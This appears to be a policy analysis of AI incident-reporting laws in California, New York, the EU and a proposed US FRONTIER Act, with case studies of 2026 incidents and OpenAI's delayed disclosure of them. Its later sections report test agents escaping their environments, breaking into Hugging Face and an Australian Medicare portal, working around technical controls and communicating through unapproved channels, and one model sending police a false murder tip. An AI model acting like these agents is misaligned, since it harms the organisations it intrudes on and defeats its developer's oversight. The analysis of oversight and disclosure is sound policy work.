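| Trigger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
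| Clock | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; police or another public safety body in imminent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
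| Public access | Exempt from the state's public records law | At a minimum, state records law protects trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, California can penalize only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any of them. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes New York's enforcement powers as aimed at large developers too.

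Incident reports to California are confidential, but the state may share them with the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). A state senator drafting an amendment to SB 53 might therefore see the reports, but only if officials decide to send them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

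### What California's definition leaves out

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
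- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

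Three of the four events require harm to have happened already. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to tell the state until someone was killed or injured. This trigger is oddly late, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights and a warning would be most useful in the months between the theft and the first injury.

Harm below the thresholds is also mostly excluded. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, attacked a retailer's computers and caused $200 million in losses but no injuries. The developer could argue that its loss of control over the agent injured no one and that the losses were far below $1 billion. A lawyer for the state might answer that harm can result from a catastrophic risk without itself being catastrophic. The developer's reading seems more natural, though no court is known to have settled the point.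 A single death that followed bad medical advice from a chatbot would probably be excluded too, because the developer had not lost control of the chatbot.

Dangerous test results are not incidents. If a developer's biologists found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, they would have learned what the model can do, but nothing would have happened yet. Only the deception clause can cover a near miss, and it does not cover a model that deceives a customer or an outside evaluator, or one that leaves its test environment without hiding the fact.

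Consumer product law is much stricter on this point. The battery company had to report two scorched packs and a laboratory result even though nobody had been hurt. If section 15(b) were worded like SB 53's clause on loss of control, the company could have waited to report until someone was burned.

There is a reasonable case for a reporting trigger narrow enough to exclude ordinary test results, because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and a state office that received every alarming transcript might miss the important ones. That reasoning does not justify leaving stolen model weights unreported.

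The definition can determine whether a developer must report an ordinary near miss. Suppose that on Monday, January 11, 2027, engineers at a hypothetical AI developer discover that an agent has left its test environment and copied files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt. Neither California nor New York requires a report. Both states might require one if the agent had also falsified the logs its developer used to monitor it and the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The report would then be due in New York by January 14 and in California by January 26. If the model was already on sale in Europe and the developer had signed the EU code, the break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due by January 16 whether or not the agent had deceived anyone.

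According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, SB 53 also requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months. More precisely, large developers must send a summary of the assessment, and they may propose a different schedule. The pathogen result might appear in that summary. It should also appear in the transparency report that a developer publishes when it releases a new model, but a developer that never releases the model doesn't have to publish a report.

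The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is not limited to official filings, so on its face it could cover a half-truth that a lobbyist told a senator's aide in private, which section 1001 of the federal criminal code probably does not cover. A developer would no doubt argue that the First Amendment protects lobbying.

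### The missing federal duty

No federal statute requires frontier developers to report dangerous incidents or test results. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to require companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule to set up regular reporting.

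Other federal laws cover parts of the problem. For example, the SEC requires public companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule concerns breaches of a company's own systems, so if an AI agent broke into another business, the rule would more likely apply to the victim than to the agent's developer.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows California's four kinds of incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so that any theft of model weights or loss of control would be reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four triggers require no harm, and that the July bill cut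 the time allowed for reporting to 72 hours from the 15 days in the sponsors' June draft.

The 72 hours would begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This is close to the CPSC's standard in that a developer could not delay the report by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. SB 53 starts its clock when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when an investigation led to discovery. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

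Under these terms, the hypothetical developer would have to report its agent's escape by January 14 even if the agent had hidden nothing. The scope of the reporting duty would depend heavily on the meaning of "loss of control," which the bill does not define. An agent that opens one forbidden file has arguably escaped control for a moment. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security make rules about the reports, and developers would lobby over those rules.

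The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment both to set up the incident reporting system and to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks through notice and comment. Developers must report through the new system, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to open it before the rulemaking begins. Companies could therefore spend up to six months negotiating the federal safety rules with no working channel for reporting incidents relevant to those rules.

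The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. The bill also forbids a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in a transparency report, which in effect bans half-truths. But the ban does not cover the developer's comments on proposed rules or its conversations with legislators.

Congress would learn little from the incident reports. Only officials with a specific need to know could see them, while Congress and the President would get an annual summary with the incidents anonymized and combined, the first by January 1, 2028. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, endorsed the bill just after agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Houchin called the escape the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed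 doors." Under the bill, Commerce would hear about such an incident within three days and state attorneys general could request the reports, but the public might never hear about it.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. The evaluators could read the developer's unredacted records, so the government would not rely entirely on the developer to disclose risks.

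The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan could introduce her version in the next Congress under a friendlier majority.

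Several narrower or competing proposals would also require reports. Senate bill S. 5601 would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report within 72 hours, but it would not cover developers without defense business. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has been with a House committee since June 25, according to LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that goes further than the FRONTIER Act as introduced. It would require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards, and loss of control over agents. Companies find dangerous capabilities through testing, so hers is one of the few proposals that might have covered the pathogen result.

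Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted its own bill and privately shared it with members of Congress. The bill would require companies to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only a federal judge could halt a model, and that the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting. A company that would have to report incidents is therefore helping to decide what counts as one. Proposing rules for its own industry is not improper, and Fisher-Price's engineer did the same for inclined sleepers.

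House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and government to look into the causes of incidents as they happen. The caucus has no subpoena power, and developers have no duty to disclose anything to it.

### Whether federal law would displace the states

The sponsors' June discussion draft and July bill treated state laws differently, and Trahan has since proposed a third approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state laws for three years. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling."

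The July bill dropped the time limit and narrowed the subject. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar one in Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. If the clause displaced those laws as soon as the bill passed, developers could have no reporting duty until Commerce opened its system.

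On November 19 Trahan proposed replacing this with a rule that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption." Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

A floor is simple to apply when laws differ in one respect. A federal deadline of 72 hours would replace California's 15 days, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and looser in another, for example with a shorter deadline but a narrower list of incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether such a law is more protective. The statute will probably have to settle this for developers to know where to send their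 reports.

At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard because states may define AI products differently. He said these differences create uncertainty and raise costs most for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who has his own bill on AI incident reports, criticized the idea of a three-year ban on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

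Schruers's argument is stronger for audits and product rules than for incident reports. Only companies that train frontier models would have to file incident reports, and few of them are small. Most of the facts in a report to California would also go into a report to New York. Both states can also accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of their own. The strongest reason for a single system is speed, because a company's engineers should not have to compare four definitions of an incident during an emergency.

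### What government testers keep secret

The Commerce Department has a small unit that tests frontier models, often before release. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers take part voluntarily. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the unit's staff.

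The center used to publish assessments of what models could do and how they compared. In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them while the government carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The tests continued. Members of Congress began asking about the silence in August. By November it had lasted about five months, nearly as long as NHTSA's silence about the Volt. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House.

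The Associated Press contrasts this secrecy with NHTSA, which crashes cars and shares the results. NHTSA doesn't always share them promptly, as the Volt case shows, but it did eventually publish a technical account of the fire, and outsiders could then judge how the agency had behaved. With CAISI, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether there is a known hazard to ask about.

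The halt is probably lawful. No statute sets a deadline for the center to publish its findings, and the Trade Secrets Act limits what its staff may release. A committee of Congress can still ask for the evaluations.

The government has a fair argument for some secrecy, since criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to choose a model and decide what to ask it. But that does not explain a halt to all publication, because the center could describe how serious a danger was without explaining how to exploit it. Some people also think that working closely with the White House could bring the center influence and money, both of which it could use. Its budget is $10 million a year, and estimates of its British counterpart's budget range from almost six to about eight times as much.

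The British institute's findings reach the public partly through the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Transformer found that recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute but none discovered by its American counterpart, CAISI.

Secrecy matters more when the government acts on what it knows. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluation had little influence on the decision, which the President's advisers fought over. If Commerce had issued an ordinary rule, it would have had to disclose the studies it relied on, as the FCC did with its studies of power lines. Export control law exempts such decisions from notice and comment, so there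 was no public record that could have included the evaluation.

The White House also did not publish the text of the voluntary framework it put in place in August 2026 for evaluating frontier models before release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under FOIA and sued. By September 15 the government had handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they only "very partly" revealed the framework. The two sides reached an agreement about the records that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents.

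Standards are not usually secret while they are being negotiated. When the CPSC proposed its battery rule, a rival manufacturer or a fire chief could read the hot-charging test and send in evidence about it. Outsiders cannot do the same for the AI testing framework because they have not seen it. The companies whose models are tested presumably know a good deal about its terms, which gives them an advantage over others who want to comment.

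A developer that ignores the voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, dated October 16, 2026, breaks no reporting law. If it falsely told the public that it followed them, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, but a developer can avoid that risk by making no such claim.

### How AI differs from cars and chemicals

Engineers broadly agree on what a battery should do, and a pack that charges while dangerously hot is defective. There is no such agreement for many AI hazards. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Under the CPSC's reasoning about knives, that skill might not be a defect, because the model would be less useful without it. The AI laws avoid this difficulty by listing events, such as a theft or a loss of control, instead of relying on a finding of defect. This gives developers a clearer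 trigger for disclosure but misses hazards that have not yet caused an event.

A legislature can require disclosure of evidence of substantial risk without defining a defect or listing accidents, as chemical law does. EPA used section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act against DuPont when there was no federal limit on PFOA. A similar clause for AI could cover the pathogen result. It would also bring disputes over its wording. Elementis spent years arguing, successfully, that its study did not have to be reported.

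The second difference is that the developer produces most of the evidence. This was also true of vinyl chloride, but any competent laboratory could have bought the gas and repeated Maltoni's cancer studies. An outside researcher cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's help, and may need a version with the safeguards switched off. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators would reduce this dependence on the developer for the very largest companies. Developers with less than $5 billion in revenue over three years would need only an annual check that they had followed their own frameworks.

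AI can also be dangerous before anyone sells it. A prototype car might injure someone at a test track, but an AI agent with an internet connection can reach strangers' computers while it is still in training. Section 15(b) would be a poor model because it applies only to products distributed in commerce. Other older laws cover earlier stages. EPA applies section 8(e) to chemicals that companies make for commercial research, and the NRC requires applicants to report defects in unbuilt reactor designs. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act follow the same approach, since their incident reports include whether the incident involved a model in internal use.

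Finally, a report can itself be dangerous. Publishing the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would let anyone repeat the attack, whereas publishing the details of a faulty battery circuit would not help anyone set fire to an apartment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced this problem for decades, and it publishes most defect reports but withholds details that would help a saboteur. Chemical plant owners must describe the worst accident their plants could have. Congress restricted access to these descriptions in 1999 because of a similar worry, and people can read them in federal reading rooms and take notes but cannot copy them.

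In software, a researcher who finds a security flaw customarily tells the manufacturer first and publishes the details later, often after 90 days, to allow time for a fix. The same sequence could work for many AI hazards, but some, such as a model's knowledge of pathogens, may have no fix that makes the details safe to publish.

These precedents all distinguish disclosure to the regulator from disclosure to the public. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep the working details of an attack out of a public docket, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that can store them securely. Secure storage matters because a government file of ways to defeat every leading AI model would be a very attractive target for hackers.

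## How delay was judged after the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the computers of outside organizations, although nobody had told them to. Two of these incidents led to legislative inquiries. One involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The other involved a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident the day after it traced the attack to its own agents. It waited at least four weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare incident.

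### Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" the next day. White House officials also received a briefing, although no federal statute required one.

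One day is fast under any reporting law, but OpenAI was much slower to notice what its agents had done. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November, the company says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI concluded who was behind the attack a week after it ended.

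California also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew of a hazard and did nothing, but if it missed them, the state would need something like the constructive knowledge rule in consumer product law. The reporting period under SB 53 starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may be at fault for an incident without being late to report it.

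It is doubtful that SB 53 required a report. Nobody was killed or injured, so the only clause that could apply is the one on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI wrote afterwards that such agents can now "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). That comes close to deception, but an agent can break a rule without hiding it. If the clause did apply, OpenAI's report to the state's Office of Emergency Services was due on August 4, and a public announcement would not have replaced it. These reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

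Members of the House wrote to OpenAI on August 10 with questions about the attack, and the company answered only some of them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent the company 16 more questions on September 9 and asked for answers by October 1. No public reply to him is known. OpenAI was not legally required to answer either letter, and Republicans will lose their Senate majority in January 2027, which will make it harder for Hawley to follow up with a subpoena.

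State officials also pressed OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model behind the attack without adequate safeguards. That is misleading, because OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that two models were involved, one of which had never been released to the public. This matters for disclosure because only the developer can watch an internal model, whereas users and outside researchers can find the faults of a released one.

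### The Medicare portal

Around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian eastern time, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and nonpublic data. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the date as June 18, which was the date in California at the time.

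Much of what followed is known from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, gave them to the Australian Parliament on November 23 after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, arranged them into a timeline.

OpenAI missed the intrusion in June and found it while reviewing past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded it by August 12. On September 10, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability." The company explained that a model had read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and it offered to brief the agency's security staff.

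Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on September 24, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not know about it for the first 54 of those days. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the government. The government had OpenAI's email for the last 14 days before Albanese's announcement.

The 29-day delay is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI was keeping the flaw from the one organization that could repair it. The portal stayed online with the weakness the agent had found, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The custom of delaying publication of a software flaw depends on telling the owner promptly.

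Neither consumer product law nor SB 53 covered the breach. The agent was not a consumer product, nobody was hurt, and an agent that breaks into someone else's website has not necessarily deceived its developer. For comparison, a company that had recorded a consumer product hazard on August 12 and taken the normal ten working days to investigate would have had to report it by August 27, the same day SB 53's 15 days would have ended. OpenAI sent its email two weeks later.

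Australian law also fit the case poorly, because its duties to report data breaches and cyberattacks fall mainly on the organization that holds the data or runs the system. Those duties would apply more naturally to Services Australia than to OpenAI. In October the government was still considering whether the intrusion itself had broken the law.

### Two weeks inside the Australian government

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff found it during a daily check of the inbox on the afternoon of Friday, September 11. The following Monday, they began testing whether the flaw was real. On Tuesday they confirmed it, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national digital intelligence agency), and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

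OpenAI deserves some of the blame for those five days. It had a team in Australia, which the Signals Directorate contacted the day after it heard about the breach. A phone call from that team in August or September would have been much harder to overlook than an email to a public inbox. Services Australia did not start checking the report until after the weekend, even though it came from a major AI company and described an intrusion into a government server. The delay may be because tip lines receive many worthless reports, but it is rare for a report to come from the company responsible for the break-in.

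The news then passed slowly up through the government. Gallagher's advisers learned of the breach on September 17. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learned of it on September 19, nine days after the email arrived, as did the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier that year.

The institute might have waited longer if one of Gallagher's staff had not asked whether anyone had told it. The staffer suggested doing so early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised." Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer at Services Australia, replied that his team had concentrated on verifying the breach and limiting the damage. OpenAI later gave much the same reason for its own delay. The reason was more convincing in McDonald's case, because his staff were repairing the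 portal in the meantime and the delay was about a third as long, but telling the institute would still have taken only one email.

The messages also show that officials worried about publicity. On September 18, a member of Gallagher's staff noticed news reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas. According to those reports, OpenAI planned to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. McDonald wrote that he would ask the company not to publish anything about the Medicare breach "without mutual agreement."

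Officials often ask a company to hold an announcement until a system is secure, but by September 18 the portal had been offline for three days. Staff were still checking its logs, which was some reason to wait, but an agreement to hold the announcement would also have let the government decide when Australians heard about a breach of a government website. Six business days from September 18 would have ended on September 28, four days after Albanese spoke. The prospect of OpenAI publishing first may have hurried him, much as Bloomberg's reporting on the Volt fire had forced NHTSA to confirm it.

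A briefing prepared for Gallagher the same day described the breach as low impact, with media considerations but no regulatory implications. The last phrase may have meant only that no regulator needed to act. But the government was already preparing AI laws for 2027, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026), and within days ministers were using the breach to argue for them.

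Australia's government had reasons to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI. It wanted American AI companies to invest in the country, and its security agencies wanted them to train models there so that the government would have some influence over the technology. Nothing in Information Age's account suggests that these interests delayed the announcement. The officials' messages are about checking the facts and managing news coverage.

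### What OpenAI told the Australian Parliament

Two parliamentary inquiries wanted to hear from OpenAI. An Australian Senate committee invited the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to a hearing on October 1. Neither company attended. CNA's *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* reports that both said the invitation had come too late. The committee would have great difficulty compelling someone who lives in California to attend.

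On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in person in Sydney before the other inquiry, a committee of both houses. He began by apologizing. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable," Information Age reported, and Kwon did not defend the delay. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting the affected organizations, but had learned that it was better to tell people early, even with partial information.

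OpenAI was searching the records of billions of agent runs, was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search by October, and eventually notified more than 100 organizations around the world. The size of the review is a plausible reason for OpenAI taking until August to find the Medicare breach, but a much weaker reason for it taking another month to report it. Kwon also described the breach as "not super-sophisticated," and a simple breach should take less time to understand.

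He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia. That counts in the company's favor, since it could have stayed silent with little risk of exposure. But OpenAI took at least 29 days to disclose this breach, which nobody else knew about, whereas it went public within a day when Hugging Face had already announced an attack and would probably have traced it. Two incidents are too few to show a pattern, and OpenAI may have considered the Medicare breach less urgent. A regulator would still want to know how quickly the company reported its other incidents, especially those the victims had not noticed.

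Kwon promised that in future OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. The company was also extending its review back to November 2025. The Australian government was considering a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome one.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also supported mandatory reporting. He said Anthropic had searched for unauthorized contact between its agents and Australian government systems and found none, and that it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found any. Such a promise is easy to make before an incident, and the company decides for itself when that period starts.

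### Disclosures by other developers

Agents from developers other than OpenAI had also strayed. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in a California court. One of them, Public Citizen, had petitioned for a lower chromium limit in 1993. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in the case, cites reports that developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events.

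The table lists two Anthropic incidents alongside the two OpenAI cases. Anadolu Agency reported the first Anthropic incident, and the nonprofits cite an ABC News report on the second.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public heard | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 19 | September 24 | Australia's prime minister |
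| Anthropic models breach three organizations during misconfigured tests | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | Before October 12 | October 12 | ABC News, citing officials |

The nonprofits open their complaint with four examples, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta are also defendants, but the opening lists no incident for either. This difference is weak evidence about whose agents behave best, because a developer with few known incidents may have safer agents, or may have searched less or told fewer people. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through old records. A developer that never looked would have had nothing to disclose, and a law that measures delay from discovery would not penalize it for being late.

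### What OpenAI was asking lawmakers to do

OpenAI was lobbying on AI rules throughout this period. It had opposed SB 53 before California adopted it in 2025. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August, the company asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law.

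| Date | The incidents | Lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 2026 | An agent enters the Medicare portal | |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role in the Hugging Face attack | |
| July 23 | | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would require federal incident reports |
| August | OpenAI has recorded the Medicare breach by August 12 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| August 20 | | Australia's Parliament sets up its joint committee on AI |
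| September 9, California time | OpenAI emails Services Australia | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules; Hawley sends his questions |
| September 24 | Albanese reveals the breach | |
| October 6 | Kwon apologizes in Sydney | Kwon supports mandatory reporting |

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. In San Francisco it was 9:42 a.m. on September 9, the day OpenAI called for national safety rules. The timing looks suspicious but fits two explanations. Someone at the company may have wanted to report the breach before asking Congress to regulate the industry, or the security team may have finished its checks that week without knowing about the policy announcement.

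Another coincidence occurred in Australia. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) notes that both houses voted on August 20 to create the joint committee. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach at least eight days earlier and did not report it for another three weeks. In its written submission to the committee, OpenAI argued that Australia would have to change its copyright laws to attract investment in data centers and AI training. If it filed that submission before September 10, committee members could have read it without knowing that one of the company's agents had been inside a government website.

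Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI delayed the notice to protect its position on any of these laws. Nothing like the Boeing employees' notes about MCAS has come to light. The Australian documents come from the government's files, so they would be unlikely to reveal a bad motive even if OpenAI had one. The record does establish, and Kwon admitted, that OpenAI knew about the breach and did not tell the victim for at least 29 days.

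OpenAI's lobbying also makes a motive harder to infer than it was in the older cases. Fisher-Price wanted a standard that its sleeper could meet, and Elementis was attacking the evidence for a stricter limit on chromium. OpenAI was asking for stricter rules, and a second break-in would have supported its argument. A company may want a strict-sounding law and still care a great deal about how the law defines an incident, or it may prefer one national rule to several state ones. These are reasonable suspicions about lobbying in general, but they do not explain why OpenAI would hide this particular breach.

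Whatever caused the delay, it could still have affected the lawmakers' work. In even-numbered years, the California Legislature ordinarily cannot pass bills after August 31, so anyone drafting changes to SB 53 that month knew about the Hugging Face attack but not the Medicare breach. The Hugging Face attack had already shown that agents could attack a real company without triggering most of the law's definitions. From the Medicare breach, lawmakers would have learned that a victim may not notice an intrusion at all, which is a strong reason to put the duty to report on the developer and to have it begin before anyone is harmed.

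OpenAI's published account of its agents had the same gap. The company released its technical report on the Hugging Face incident on August 26, two weeks after it had recorded the Medicare breach. Because the report covered only one incident, leaving Medicare out did not by itself make it a half-truth, but suggesting that Hugging Face was an isolated case would have. If House members asked about other incidents in their letters of August 10, a complete answer sent after August 12 would have had to mention Medicare, although OpenAI was free not to answer.

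### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an ongoing investigation of the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

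The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it was breaking its own internal policies and testing models in an environment it should have known was insecure. The state also bases the claim on OpenAI's conduct, arguing that the company allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission.

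The second claim, public nuisance, concerns unsafe development, training and testing. In California, a public nuisance is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing models unsafely. OpenAI could reply that developers have to test models without their usual safeguards to find out what the models can do. That would justify the tests, but not running them where the agents could reach the internet.

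Neither claim appears to be based on late reporting. On the front page of its complaint, the state cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, and International Business Times UK's summary of the two claims does not mention a missed deadline. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over practices that another statute makes unlawful, so a breach of SB 53's reporting rules could in principle support the first claim. But California would have to show that one of the incidents met SB 53's narrow definition.

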